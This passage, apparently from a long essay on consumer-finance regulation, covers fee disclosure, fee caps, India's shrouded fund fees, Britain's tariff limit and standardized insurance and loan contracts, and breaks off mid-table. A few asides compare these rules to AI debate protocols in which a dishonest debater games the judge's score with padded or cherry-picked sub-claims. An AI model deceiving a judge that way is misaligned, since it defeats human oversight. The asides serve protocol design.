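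The formulas could also produce trading costs of zero or less. To measure these costs, a fund compared the price at which it traded with the market price when it sent the order. If the market moved in its favour in between, the fund recorded a negative cost. Such movements should cancel out over thousands of trades, but they might not for a fund that made few.

The risk score runs from 1 to 7 and depends mainly on how much a product's price has moved, so it can understate the risk of an investment that rarely trades. Shares in venture capital trusts, UK funds that invest in small young companies, could get a low score because their quoted prices hardly changed.

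The return scenarios caused the most concern. For most funds, the formula projected an "unfavourable", a "moderate" and a "favourable" outcome from the previous five years' returns. Share prices had risen strongly in the five years before 2018, so a fund that had gained 12 percent a year would show a moderate scenario of close to 12 percent a year before costs. In the month the document became compulsory, the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warned that such figures might be too optimistic and let firms add explanations.

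Regulators later changed the formulas. Since January 2023, EU rules have required most funds to base their scenarios on at least ten years of results. The FCA, which could set its own rules after Brexit, replaced the scenarios in 2022 with a written description of what could affect returns. It also required venture capital trusts to have a risk score of at least 6.

These failures differ from the Mexican one because a firm could follow the EU formulas honestly and still publish a misleading figure. The main complaints concerned firms that had done so. The EU failures are good evidence that a formula can fail for products its designers did not have in mind, but they don't show that sellers redesigned products to exploit it.

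### The UK and EU rules in 2026

The UK is now replacing the document. The FCA published its final rules in *Supporting informed decision making* (2025). Firms have been able to use the new "product summary" since April 2026 and must use it from 8 June 2027. The FCA has dropped the fixed template, saying that consumers rarely read the old documents and that most participants in its tests did not find them engaging. It still prescribes how firms calculate costs, risk and past performance, but firms will design the layout themselves. This is risky, given that the Peruvian banks' own designs failed.

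The FCA also changed what goes into the figures. Its consumer testing supported a single headline number for costs, and that number will be the fund's ongoing charges. Firms must disclose one-off charges and direct trading costs, such as brokers' commissions, but need not include them in the headline number. Indirect trading costs, which arise from the prices at which a fund buys and sells, will no longer appear in the disclosures.

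The FCA had a sensible reason for taking one-off charges out of the headline figure, since an entry charge spread over ten years of investing doesn't belong in a 12-month figure. But the change gives firms some room to move costs into one-off charges. For example, one fund might charge 0.9 percent a year, and another 0.5 percent a year plus 2 percent on entry. The second has the lower headline figure, but an investor who sells after two years pays about 3 percent in the second fund and 1.8 percent in the first. Whether firms will do this depends partly on how prominently they and their distributors show the other charges.

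Closed-ended funds, whose shares investors buy and sell on a stock exchange, objected to such cost figures. They argued that running costs reduce the value of the fund's assets but only indirectly affect the share price, which is what investors receive. The FCA kept these funds in the regime because they compete with other funds for the same small investors. Leaving them out would have made their costs harder to compare and given them an advantage over funds that had to publish a figure.

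The EU is keeping its document and revising it. On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament approved a regulation that adds a "Product at a glance" section. According to the law firm Linklaters, in *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026), this section will give the type of product, the risk score, the total costs, the recommended holding period and any insurance benefits. The regulation allows documents to show past performance where it is meaningful, and calls for scenarios based on realistic data and plausible assumptions. The three-page limit remains. Linklaters expected most of the changes to apply from around the second quarter of 2029.

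On the same day, Parliament voted down a companion directive on investor protection. It failed by 15 votes, according to *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), a statement from Renew Europe, the political group of Parliament's lead negotiator. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS) notes in its *Plenary round-up* (2026) that the matter now rests with the Council, which represents the member governments.

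The directive would have required firms to compare the cost and performance of many products with those of similar ones, and to stop selling any they could not show to be good value. Linklaters describes this as a check that firms would carry out and regulators would supervise. The check would not have relied on investors reading a number correctly. For now, the EU has a clearer summary but not this check.

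### What makes an index exploitable

Suppose a product has two fees, x and y, and an official index combines them as wx + vy, where w and v are weights. A buyer's true cost is ax + by, where a and b depend on how she uses the product. If the seller cuts x by 1 point and raises y by w/v points, the index stays the same, but her cost changes by b(w/v) − a. She pays more whenever w/v is greater than a/b, which means that x has more weight relative to y in the index than in her own cost.

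In Mexico, w/v was about 2.1, and a/b was the worker's annual salary divided by her balance. A worker whose balance was more than about 48 percent of her annual salary would therefore lose from the trade within a year. Assuming a steady salary, the average contribution fee, and the 5 percent return in CONSAR's formula, a worker would pass that point after about eight years of contributions. The one-year formula was roughly right for people early in their careers and became less accurate the longer they saved.

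Sellers can exploit wrong weights in an index only if buyers follow the index and sellers can change their fees. Before July 2005 few workers paid attention to the index, so funds gained little by designing their fees around it. When CONSAR made the index prominent, workers had a reason to compare funds, and funds had a reason to study the formula.

A single set of weights cannot suit every buyer when people use a product differently. One remedy is to calculate a figure for each buyer. The pension system's records already held each worker's salary and balance, and every worker received her own statement, so CONSAR could probably have printed on it what each fund would cost her. It would still have had to guess how long she would stay in formal work. Duarte and Hastings mention personalized costs as one option for future research. Another is to let a single expert buyer, such as an employer,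 choose for many people.

A debate protocol could create the same problem by giving the judge one score for each argument. If the score were the share of a debater's sub-claims that pass a check, a debater whose case depends on one false sub-claim could score 97.5 percent by adding 39 true ones that hardly matter. The false sub-claim should count for nearly everything, because the conclusion fails without it. Weighting it correctly would require working out how much the conclusion depends on each sub-claim, which in a complicated argument may be as hard as judging the original question.

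## Caps on fees and interest rates

Disclosure boxes and official indices work only if buyers use them, but a fee cap lowers a charge whether or not anyone notices it, and the regulator needs no formula for a typical buyer. The standard objection is that sellers will recover the lost revenue through another charge, which is why critics compare such regulation to Whac-A-Mole. Even some supporters of limits on late fees, such as Sendhil Mullainathan, Michael Barr and Eldar Shafir, worried that lenders would adjust other rates and fees to compensate.

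### How much of a capped fee comes back

The displacement share, D, is the part of the lost revenue that sellers recover elsewhere:

D = rise in uncapped charges / fall in capped charges

Both changes are relative to what customers would have paid without the cap. In the invented card example, a $10 cap on late fees cost the issuer an average of $30 per customer. If the issuer raises its rate from 10 to 13 percent, it recovers the full $30, and D is 1. If it raises the rate only to 11 percent, D is 10/30, or about 0.33, and customers as a group keep two-thirds of the saving.

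Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, identify two situations in which D should be 1. The first is perfect competition, where an issuer only breaks even and must replace every dollar it loses. The second is when shoppers notice all the charges and so care only about the total price. An issuer that has already chosen its most profitable total has no reason to change it, so it raises the interest rate to restore that total.

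A cap can save customers money only if issuers have profits to lose and shoppers overlook at least part of the capped fee. Even then, issuers may recover some of the lost revenue by raising their advertised prices. Losing $30 per customer in overlooked fees affects an issuer much like a $30 rise in the cost of serving each customer. A seller with market power often passes on only part of a cost increase, because a higher advertised price drives customers away. In the textbook case, a monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve passes on half of the increase.

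A debate designer could calculate a similar ratio using wrong verdicts instead of dollars. After a rule restricts one tactic, the designer would divide the increase in wrong verdicts that other tactics cause by the decrease in wrong verdicts that the restricted tactic causes. The ratio would depend on how well a dishonest debater's next-best tactic works on the judge.

### What the CARD Act saved

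The CARD Act of 2009 limited several credit card fees. Harvey thought the Act's direct restrictions were more useful than its disclosures. From February 2010, US issuers could not charge a fee for a purchase above the credit limit unless the cardholder had agreed to such fees in advance. From August 2010, they generally could not charge more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 if one of the previous six payments had also been late.

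Agarwal and colleagues measured the effects using monthly records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest card-issuing banks. They compared changes on consumer cards with changes on small-business cards, which the Act did not cover. Simply comparing fees before and after the Act would have been misleading because the US economy was recovering from a financial crisis. The two kinds of card are otherwise similar, since the owner of a small business personally guarantees the card debt and banks check her personal credit score. Fees and interest on both had moved in parallel before the Act.

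The fees were largest for people with poor credit. Before the limits took effect, borrowers with FICO scores (a common US measure of credit risk) below 620 paid 23.3 percent of their balances a year in fees, more than they paid in interest. The table shows how much the limits reduced fees.

| Credit score | Fall in fees, as a share of average daily balances | Saving per account per year |
|---|---|---|
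| Below 660 | 5.3 percentage points | $57.69 |
| 660 or above | 0.5 percentage points | $7.59 |
| All accounts | 1.6 percentage points | $22.58 |

The 1.6 percent saving comes to $11.9 billion a year when applied to the $744 billion that Americans owed on credit cards in early 2010. This assumes that the saving rate was the same across the whole market as at the eight banks, whose cards in the data carried about 30 percent of that debt.

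Fees for exceeding the credit limit almost vanished. Banks mostly continued to allow these purchases without charging a fee, rather than declining them. Late fees fell by less, then partly rose again. Banks had apparently given every customer a clean record in August 2010, so at first they could charge only $25. The rule allowed $35 for repeat lateness, and as customers missed more payments, $35 fees became more common than $25 fees by November 2010. The lower fees did not make customers pay late more often.

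Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks recovered the money through interest. For borrowers with scores below 660, their best estimate of D was −0.09, so interest charges fell very slightly relative to those on small-business cards. They also found no increase in other fees or in the banks' income from merchants. Average credit limits and balances did not fall measurably, though the estimate for new accounts was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful drop.

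The estimate of D is less precise than the $11.9 billion figure may suggest. Agarwal and colleagues could rule out only values above 0.61 with 95 percent confidence. If D had been 0.61 for all borrowers, their savings would still have been about $4.6 billion a year.

### Why the fees did not return

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that borrowers had not noticed the fees and that competition between issuers was weak. The profit figures support the conclusion about competition. Just before the limits took effect, banks earned 7.9 percent of balances on borrowers with scores below 620, but lost money on those with scores between 660 and 719. Banks could give up some fee income from the riskiest borrowers and still have a reason to lend to them.

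The Act restricted interest rate increases on existing accounts but left banks free to set higher rates on new ones. The restriction therefore does not explain why interest on new accounts did not rise by anything close to the 5.3 points needed to replace the lost fees. It also seems unlikely that banks kept rates low to avoid further regulation, since their main lobby group was arguing that the Act had made credit more expensive.

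Most banks issue consumer and small-business cards from the same business units. If those units responded to the Act by raising rates on both, a comparison between the two kinds of card would miss it. The data also end in December 2011, less than two years after the first fee limits. Agarwal and colleagues note that issuers may invent new fees in the long run, as Harvey says they did in the decades after the Schumer box.

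The Act's limits on rate increases make it hard for a bank to charge a customer more once she turns out to be risky. The bank may therefore set a higher rate for everyone at the start, which would help risky borrowers at the expense of safe ones. In a 2019 study of these limits, Scott Nelson found that the Act still left consumers better off overall, according to Mukharlyamov and Sarin (2019), *Price Regulation in Two-Sided Markets*. *Does Price Regulation Affect Competition?* (2019) uses card solicitations to study whether issuers compete less hard for new customers, which average borrowing costs cannot show.

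The Act's repayment disclosure allows an unusually direct comparison between a cap and a disclosure rule. Since February 2010, monthly statements have had to show how long repayment would take with only minimum payments, and what monthly payment would clear the debt in 36 months. The share of accounts paying roughly the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 percent. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that this change saved at most $57 million a year, about one two-hundredth of the estimated saving from the fee limits. That upper bound assumes that everyone who responded would otherwise have paid nothing that month. The disclosure may have saved less than the limits partly because many people who banked online never opened the statement that contained it.

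As of December 2026, large credit card issuers can still charge roughly $30 for a first late payment and $40 for a repeat without having to justify the amount. These limits are close to those that *Bureau cuts penalty, additional late fees for large credit card issuers* (regreport.info, 2024) gives for the period before a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that would have cut both to $8. A court struck down the rule in April 2025 with the Bureau's own support, but Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB, in major turnabout, to revisit credit-card late fees* that the Bureau planned to question issuers about late fees again.

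### Debit cards and the end of free accounts

A cap on debit card fees worked out much less well. When someone pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays an interchange fee to the customer's bank, and the shop bears the cost. The Durbin Amendment, part of a 2010 financial reform law, led the Federal Reserve to cap this fee for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. In October 2011, the fee on an average $38 purchase fell from 43 to 24 cents. Senator Richard Durbin expected shops to pass the saving on to their customers.

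Mukharlyamov and Sarin compared large banks with exempt smaller ones, and petrol stations whose fees fell a lot with those whose fees fell little. They estimated these annual gains and losses, in billions of dollars.

| Group | From lower interchange fees | From higher account fees | From lower shop prices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | −5.5 | +2.3 | 0 | −3.2 |
| Merchants | +5.5 | 0 | −1.5 | +4.0 |
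| Consumers | 0 | −2.3 | +1.5 | −0.8 |

These figures give a D of 2.3/5.5, or 0.42. The cap reduced the share of basic accounts that were free to all customers from 61 to 28 percent, and the average monthly fee rose from $3.07 to $5.92. Customers could avoid the fee by keeping a minimum balance, so mainly those with little money paid it. The $1.5 billion in lower retail prices is an upper limit extrapolated from petrol stations, so consumers may have lost more than $0.8 billion.

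Other estimates of the share of lost income that banks recovered vary widely. In *Competition and complementarities in retail banking*, Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech (2018) put it at more than 90 percent, up from about 30 percent in their 2014 draft. Mukharlyamov and Sarin argue that the later figure is too high because it does not account for the growth of deposits at large banks. In their own study, published in 2025, they described the recovered share only as "significant" and added that faster adoption of credit cards, which carry higher interchange fees, had probably reduced or even eliminated merchants' savings.

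More recent work also finds that debit card users lost. NBER's *Who Ultimately Pays Credit Card Interchange Fees?* (2026), a summary of research by Mark Egan and colleagues, puts their losses in rewards and free accounts at about $9.6 billion. In that analysis, credit card users gained most from lower retail prices, although the cap did not apply to their cards.

Mukharlyamov and Sarin attribute the difference from the CARD Act to what the fees had paid for. In their view, late fees exploited customers' mistakes, while interchange fees had subsidized free accounts that attracted people to debit cards. This is plausible, but few account holders would have noticed interchange fees either, so inattention alone does not distinguish the two cases. The results are also closer than they first appear. Agarwal and colleagues could not rule out a D of 0.42 for the CARD Act, though they could rule out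 a D above 0.9.

The debit cap also shows why D is an incomplete measure of harm. Mukharlyamov and Sarin estimate that banks recovered less than half of their losses. Consumers were still worse off, because merchants received most of the benefit of the cap and consumers paid the new account fees.

### When lenders stop lending

An interest rate cap leaves a lender with fewer ways to recover its income than a late-fee cap does. A lender that cannot lend profitably to a risky borrower at the legal maximum may turn her away. Chile, which also introduced a standardized loan contract, began gradually lowering its maximum rate on consumer loans in 2013. José Ignacio Cuesta and Alberto Sepúlveda studied a reduction of 20 percentage points. In a 2019 draft, cited in Marginal Revolution's *Price Regulation in Credit Markets*, they found that interest rates on the loans people took out fell by 9 percent,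 but the number of loans fell by 19 percent.

D would be zero here if lenders added no new charges, even though many people could no longer borrow. The 9 percent fall in rates may also overstate the benefit to people who could still borrow. Risky borrowers pay the highest rates, so the average falls when they leave the market, even if nobody else gets a lower rate.

Cuesta and Sepúlveda used a model of loan applications, pricing and repayment to estimate the overall effect on borrowers. The loss equaled 3.5 percent of average income in the draft and 2.5 percent in a later version, and riskier borrowers lost more. In the draft, a cap did less harm where a few banks dominated the market, but borrowers lost even under a monopoly. Inferring a loan's value from people's decision to apply for it could exaggerate these losses if some people borrow by mistake. However, survey evidence in the draft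 pointed to greater financial distress after the change, which suggests that many of the lost loans had been useful.

Madeira (2019) found a smaller but still substantial loss of access by comparing Chileans whose risk would have justified an interest rate slightly above the cap with similar people whose risk would have justified a rate slightly below it. Being above the cap reduced the probability of getting credit by an average of 8.7 percent.

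This evidence is relevant to a US proposal to cap credit card interest at 10 percent. PYMNTS's *How a 10% Credit Card Rate Cap Could Change Rewards Funding* (2026) reports that the White House signalled on 21 November that it would work on the idea with the incoming Congress. Such a cap would differ greatly from the CARD Act's fee limits. In the accounts that Agarwal and colleagues studied, banks wrote off 30.8 percent of balances a year for borrowers with credit scores below 620. Those losses came during a severe recession, but even much lower losses would make lending to these borrowers at 10 percent unprofitable without large fees.

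### India's two kinds of fund

Sellers can also respond to a rule by launching a different product. In April 2006 India's securities regulator, SEBI, changed how mutual funds could charge new investors. Open-end funds, which accept new money at any time, had to take an entry fee out of the initial investment. Closed-end funds, which accept money only at launch, had to charge "initial issue expenses", which they could take gradually, usually over three years. The rule set how each type of fund charged its fee but did not lower the maximum, which was 6 percent for both.

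The gradual fee was much harder to see. On a 100-rupee investment, a 6 percent fee spread over three years comes to about 0.0055 rupees a day, which an investor could easily mistake for normal movement in the fund's value. Advertisements for closed-end funds typically promised no entry fee and left the issue expenses to the later pages of the offer document.

Fund companies started 45 closed-end funds in the 22 months after the rule, compared with two in the 66 months before it, according to *The Impact of Shrouded Fees* (Anagol and Kim, 2012). The 45 funds raised $7.6 billion. They charged about 6 percent, compared with an average of 1.75 percent for new open-end funds, and their returns were no better.

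In January 2008 SEBI also required new closed-end funds to charge a visible entry fee. They could still charge up to 6 percent, but fund companies started no closed-end funds in the next 20 months. This is strong evidence that companies had launched the funds because investors overlooked the earlier fee. Investors who simply preferred to pay gradually would have chosen the more expensive funds only if they discounted future costs by more than 200 percent a year.

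In a draft of the study, Anagol and Kim (2010) estimated that investors lost about $500 million. That seems high, since the fee gap of 4.25 percentage points on $7.6 billion is only about $320 million. They also caution that the 2008 rule may not have saved investors this money, because some may have moved to other products with hidden fees, such as endowment life insurance.

SEBI later banned the distribution fees that funds had used to pay brokers' commissions. Anagol, Marisetty and colleagues (2017), in *On the impact of regulating commissions*, found no evidence that the ban reduced the flow of money into funds. They think the most likely reason is that fund companies kept paying brokers substantial commissions from other revenue.

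## Standard contracts and limits on the number of products

India's fund companies got around a rule on fees by launching a different kind of fund. Product standardization makes such workarounds harder, because it restricts the products themselves. It can help even shoppers who don't read the terms, since the regulator has chosen those terms for them. But it can remove products that some customers had good reason to want.

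### Britain's four-tariff limit

Households in Great Britain have been able to choose their gas and electricity suppliers since 1999. The energy is the same whoever sells it, so shoppers mainly need to compare price and service. By 2008, household energy bills had more than doubled in four years. The regulator, Ofgem, was concerned because the former regional electricity monopolies charged more in their old territories, where many customers had never switched, than elsewhere.

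In 2009 the energy regulator Ofgem restricted price differences that did not reflect costs. Later, in its Retail Market Review, it limited each supplier to four core tariffs, restricted discounts, and banned "multi-tier" tariffs, which charge one price for the first block of energy and another for the rest. Ofgem's *Responses to CMA Notice of Remedies* (2015) called the earlier market a "confusopoly". Ofgem hoped that simpler choices would encourage more people to compare suppliers, and that suppliers would then have to compete harder. It described the strictest rules as a temporary "reset" that it would probably remove over time.

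The four-tariff limit applied to each supplier, not to the whole market. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigated the energy market from 2014 to 2016, counted 34 companies selling both gas and electricity to households. Four tariffs from each would make 136, too many for a person to compare from leaflets without a comparison website.

Suppliers withdrew some tariffs around the time the rules came in and told the CMA that the rules were the reason. Ofgem replied that some of these statements might be inaccurate, because suppliers had dropped certain tariffs for commercial reasons. Suppliers had to withdraw multi-tier tariffs in any case. A supplier limited to four tariffs would also have had little reason to use one for a small group of customers with unusual needs.

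The CMA concluded in 2016 that the rules had harmed competition by limiting the products that suppliers could design and making it harder for comparison websites to compete with each other. A website might attract customers by negotiating an exclusive discount with a supplier, but the supplier would have had to use one of its four permitted tariffs to provide it. Ofgem pointed out that such deals had been uncommon even before the limit, so something else may have been discouraging them.

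Ofgem's main evidence in favour of the rules came from its surveys. In 2015, 83 percent of people who had recently switched thought they were paying less or would do so in the long run, up from 77 percent in 2014. This is weak evidence because it measures what switchers believed, not what they paid. Energy prices had also stopped rising. According to the CMA's *Energy market investigation* (2016), gas prices fell by nearly 5 percent in real terms in 2015, which could have made switchers feel better about their decisions regardless of the tariff rules. Ofgem accepted that the early results showed no significant increase in the number of people engaging with the market, but thought the rules needed more time.

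Ofgem had a stronger argument against relying on comparison websites instead. Only 44 percent of recent switchers had used one, and 16 percent of consumers had no internet access. Ofgem also warned that suppliers could use a wider range of discounts to rank high on the websites, much as Mexico's pension funds did well in the official fee table by moving charges from one fee to another.

The limit did not address the gap between what active and inactive customers paid. About 70 percent of the six largest suppliers' customers were on standard variable tariffs, the default for people who do not choose a deal. Between 2011 and mid-2015, these suppliers earned about 11 percent more per unit of electricity, and 15 percent more per unit of gas, from customers on standard tariffs than from others. That period began well before the four-tariff limit, so the figures don't measure its effect. But they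 suggest why that effect could only be modest, since people who never look at a supplier's tariffs gain little from having fewer to choose from.

In the spring of 2016, a month after the CMA provisionally recommended abolishing the four-tariff limit, Ofgem announced in *Changes to our Retail Market Review reforms* that it would stop enforcing the limit. Suppliers could offer as many tariffs as they liked, but Ofgem still expected them to make new ones easy to understand and compare. Political pressure over prices continued, and in 2018 Parliament passed a law requiring Ofgem to cap default tariffs. The cap reached the customers whom the limit had largely missed, because it lowered their prices without requiring them to choose anything.

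### Seven designs for health insurance

Massachusetts fixed what health insurance plans would charge patients but did not limit how many plans insurers could sell. In late 2009, six insurers offered 25 plans on the state's unsubsidized insurance exchange, a marketplace for people who had no offer of insurance from an employer and whose incomes were too high for state subsidies. The plans differed in their deductibles (what a patient pays before the insurance starts), their fixed charges for visits, and the percentage of a hospital bill that patients paid. A shopper might have to decide whether 20 percent of the cost of a hospital stay was better or worse than a flat $500.

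In 2010 the exchange allowed only seven combinations of these charges, from a cheap bronze plan to a generous gold one. A board member said shoppers would no longer have to worry about a "gotcha". Insurers could still set their premiums, within limits, and choose the doctors and hospitals in their networks.

The number of plans went up because insurers now sold designs they had not offered before. If all six insurers sold all seven designs, a shopper had 42 plans. The exchange made this manageable by changing its website. The old site had listed every plan in order of premium, while the new one asked shoppers to choose one of the seven designs first and then an insurer.

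Ericson and Starc (2013), in *How Product Standardization Affects Choice*, compared people who enrolled just before the change with similar people who enrolled just after it. The later group chose more generous insurance, and the insurers' market shares shifted substantially. Changes in relative premiums explained little of this. Ericson and Starc identified two other causes. A shopper might choose differently because her preferred insurer now offered a design it had not sold before (the availability effect), or because she gave more weight to a feature that had been there all along (the valuation effect).

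They also ran an experiment with hypothetical choices to separate the effect of the new plans from that of the new website. One group saw the old plans on the old site, another saw the new plans on the new site, and a third saw the new plans on the old site. The first two groups' choices reproduced the main changes on the real exchange. The third group's choices showed that the results would have been different if Massachusetts had standardized the plans without changing the website. A regulator that copied only the seven plan designs might therefore not get the same outcome.

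The published version of the study is less encouraging about competition. The 2013 draft estimated that standardization made consumers better off, although insurers took back part of the gain by adjusting their premiums. Ericson and Starc (2016), in *How product standardization affects choice*, no longer include that estimate in the abstract and report that buyers did not become more sensitive to price. The article also explains the changes in buyers' choices more clearly. New plans account for most of the movement between insurers, while buyers moved to more generous coverage mainly because they weighed the plans' features differently.

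The benefit is hard to estimate. If a new website changes how much people care about a deductible, a researcher has to decide whether their old choices or their new ones better reflect what they want. The 2013 draft estimated the benefit both ways and found a gain each time, but the sizes differed.

The price result differs from that of the key-facts experiments on loans, where a common layout roughly tripled price sensitivity. The old Massachusetts website may explain part of the difference. It already made price prominent by sorting plans by premium, whereas the new site directed shoppers first to the level of coverage. The plans also still differed in ways that mattered, so a shopper may sensibly pay more for an insurer whose network includes her doctor.

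Networks are also an obvious place for displacement, because an insurer that can no longer save money by raising the deductible on a gold plan can contract with fewer hospitals instead. Ericson and Starc's main data cover only November 2009 to February 2010, which is long enough to show a change in premiums but probably too short to show a gradual narrowing of networks.

### Identical plans at different prices

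Medigap comes closer to removing every difference except price. It is private insurance that covers some of the costs Medicare, the US health programme for older people, leaves to the patient. Since the early 1990s, federal rules have required most insurers to sell it in a small number of standard plans, each identified by a letter. Two companies' versions of Plan G cover the same costs, and neither has a better network.

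Premiums for the same lettered Medigap plan still vary widely between insurers. Ericson and Starc note that Starc's earlier research found that buyers preferred some brands over others even though the plans were financially identical. Some of these preferences may be reasonable, since one insurer may answer the phone faster or handle claims better. But they also let a well-known company charge more for the same coverage without losing all its customers, even though standardization made the plans comparable.

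Medigap's administrators have said in interviews that the standard plans reduced confusion. Any further effect is hard to establish because several other rules changed at the same time. Ericson and Starc knew of no study that had isolated the effect on price competition.

### Why a shorter menu can save money

Oregon provides better evidence on the number of choices. From 2008 the state negotiated health insurance plans for school employees. Between 9 and 13 plans were available each year, and each of roughly 240 school districts chose which to offer its staff. The state limited districts to four plans until 2011, then removed the limit. *Improving the Quality of Choices in Health Insurance Markets* (Abaluck and Gruber, 2016) uses the resulting differences in the plans offered to study about 63,000 employees a year.

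Only 36 percent of employees chose the plan that would have cost them least. According to the study's introduction, the average employee could have saved $1,012 a year, or 38 percent of total costs. The abstract gives a more cautious figure of over $600 for the typical employee. Some people may have paid extra for a wider choice of doctors, but Abaluck and Gruber still found large mistakes after allowing for other differences between plans.

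Helping people choose achieved little. Abaluck and Gruber compared employees who chose to switch plans with those who had to switch because their plan had closed, and concluded that more active choice would bring small improvements at most. In a randomized trial, the state gave some employees software that recommended plans, but many ignored the software or its advice, and some of the advice was poor. But employees saved money when their district offered fewer plans.

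Abaluck and Gruber found little evidence for the obvious explanation, that long menus overwhelm people. Employees chose about as well from a long menu as from a short one, but the additional plans on the long menus were worse on average.

Suppose a district offers three plans that would cost an employee $2,000, $2,200 and $2,400 a year. If she picks one at random, she pays $2,200 on average. If the district then adds two plans costing $2,900 and $3,000 and she still picks at random, her average cost rises to $2,500, even though she is no more confused than before.

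Abaluck and Gruber's use of total costs matters because forgone savings alone can be misleading. Forgone savings are the cost of the plan a person chose minus the cost of the cheapest plan on her menu. If the district dropped the $2,000 plan from the original three, her average forgone savings would fall from $200 to $100, but she would pay $100 more. In Oregon, employees' total costs fell along with their forgone savings when menus were shorter.

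The effect of limiting the number of products therefore depends greatly on who chooses which ones remain. Oregon's districts chose plans for their employees, and had some reason to leave out bad ones. Britain's energy suppliers chose which four of their own tariffs to keep, and had more reason to keep the profitable ones. Similarly, if a debate protocol allows each debater only a few sub-claims, a dishonest debater will choose the ones most likely to mislead the judge, unless someone else has a say in the choice.

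The Oregon study does not cover how insurers respond when fewer plans are offered. The state negotiated premiums centrally, so a district's decision to drop a plan did not change the price of the others. That made it easier to isolate how employees chose, but in an ordinary market an insurer with fewer rivals might raise its premiums.

The federal insurance exchange, HealthCare.gov, has combined the Massachusetts approach with a limit on the number of plans. From 2023 it required insurers to offer standardized plans alongside their own designs. For 2025 it generally limited each insurer to two non-standard plans for each level of coverage and type of network in an area. Insurers on such an exchange still compete through their premiums and networks, which Massachusetts also did not standardize.

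### Chile's standard loan contract

Chile introduced a standard contract and a disclosure rule a year apart, so the two can be compared. A 2011 law created a contract called Universal Credit for bank loans below a certain size. The contract left out the unnecessary insurance that banks often added to loans, listed all the fees and stated the total cost by month. Banks had to show it to every eligible borrower, but borrowers could choose a different loan. A 2012 law extended the clearer disclosure to all consumer loans, while the standard contract remained available only for loans below the size limit.

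Kulkarni, Truffa and Iberti (2020), in *Removing the Fine Print*, compared borrowers just below the cutoff with borrowers just above it. A bank could bias such a comparison by persuading customers to borrow slightly more and so avoid the standard contract. This is less likely in Chile because people borrow in pesos, but the law set the cutoff in *unidades de fomento*, a unit of account whose value in pesos changes daily with inflation.

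Suppose the cutoff is 1,000 units and a family wants to borrow 22 million pesos. If a unit is worth 21,950 pesos on the day they sign, the loan comes to 1,002 units and they do not see the standard contract. If a unit is worth 22,050 pesos that day, the loan comes to 998 units and they see it. Families who choose a round number of pesos therefore fall above or below the cutoff more or less by chance. Kulkarni and colleagues found no unusual cluster of loans on either side of the cutoff, and borrowers on the two sides had similar incomes, ages and credit risk.

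| Period | Just below the cutoff | Just above the cutoff | Difference in missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2011 law | Ordinary contracts | Ordinary contracts | Little |
| After the 2011 law | Standard contract offered, with clearer disclosure | Ordinary contracts | 14.4 percentage points lower below the cutoff |
| After the 2012 law | Standard contract offered, with clearer disclosure | Clearer disclosure only | Not statistically significant |

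Delinquency, meaning missed payments, fell by 14.4 percentage points, or about 40 percent. Default fell by 1.6 points, or 94 percent, from a very low level. Interest rates did not change noticeably at the cutoff, so cheaper credit does not explain these declines. The borrowers may have been better prepared for their monthly payments or avoided add-ons they could not afford.

Kulkarni and colleagues credit the improvement to disclosure. Offering both the standard contract and better disclosure reduced missed payments by 14.4 points compared with offering neither. Once everyone had better disclosure, also offering the standard contract made no measurable difference. If disclosure had a similar effect in both years, then it accounts for roughly the whole 14.4 points. The comparison cannot show what the standard contract would have done without better disclosure, because no group of borrowers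 was offered the contract alone.

The result also applies to unusual borrowers. The cutoff was around $40,000, while the average consumer loan was about $3,400. People who borrow $40,000 without collateral are richer and better educated than most borrowers, and probably better able to use a clear statement of costs.

Kulkarni and colleagues grouped borrowers by the average education of their neighbourhoods and followed each group through both reforms, using neighbourhoods where people had typically finished high school as the comparison. After the standard contract appeared, missed payments in less educated neighbourhoods fell by 10 percentage points relative to that comparison group. In the most educated neighbourhoods, missed payments did not fall significantly until the 2012 disclosure law, after which they fell by 10 points.

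The researchers conclude that disclosure helps financially sophisticated borrowers, while standard terms help those who find contracts hard to study. A borrower who understands a clear statement of costs may use it to plan her payments or look for a better loan. A borrower who will not read even a clear contract can still benefit if the bank has removed the costly insurance from it.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the cutoff. The comparison group went through the same reforms, so the figures show which neighbourhoods improved more, not how much each improved in total. The 2011 contract also came with better disclosure, so it is hard to attribute the early gains in less educated neighbourhoods to standard terms alone. The draft reports that missed payments in these neighbourhoods were also 5 points lower under the disclosure law, but the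 World Bank's *Removing the fine print*, a summary by the same researchers, says these borrowers did not seem to default less with increased disclosure.

The study's two main results are also hard to reconcile. Near the cutoff, well-off borrowers benefited greatly from the disclosure that came with the 2011 contract. Yet the most educated neighbourhoods showed no significant benefit from that contract until disclosure became general a year later. Loan size may explain the difference, since most people in those neighbourhoods were borrowing far less than $40,000. Alternatively, Kulkarni and colleagues suggest, sophisticated borrowers may study a contract less carefully when they know it is standard.

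Interest rates followed a similar pattern. More educated borrowers got better rates after both reforms. Among less educated borrowers, rates became more spread out, which suggests that many were still not finding the best offer. Montoya, Noton and Solis (2018) found in *Financial Education, Disclosure Policy and Credit Market Outcomes* that Chile's requirement to disclose the annual percentage rate opened a gap of 0.9 percentage points, or about 5 percent of the average rate, between the interest rates of borrowers with and without financial education.

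Borrowers as a whole may still have gained. Truffa, Kulkarni and Iberti use a model of the loan market to estimate that Chile's simpler, more standard presentation of loans lowered interest rates by 1.8 percentage points, and that consumers would be 15 percent better off in the long run. The average rate could fall while the gap between more and less educated borrowers widened, if educated borrowers received most of the benefit.

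*Protecting buyers from fine print* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2016) models a monopolist whose customers usually do not read its terms. In the model, a rule that requires good terms makes customers better off, but a rule that bans only the worst terms may make them worse off, because the monopolist may stop offering terms better than the minimum. This could happen if customers who no longer fear the worst terms also stop checking for better ones. Chile's contract did more than ban one bad clause, which may be part of why it helped, but borrowers remained free to sign something else.

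### The cost of losing variety

A disclosure box leaves every product on sale, but a standard contract or a limit on the number of products may remove some. An invented energy market with two tariffs illustrates the loss. Tariff A costs £100 a year plus 20p per unit. Tariff B has no fixed charge and costs 30p per unit. Half of households use 500 units a year and the other half use 2,000.

| Household | Yearly cost on tariff A | Yearly cost on tariff B |
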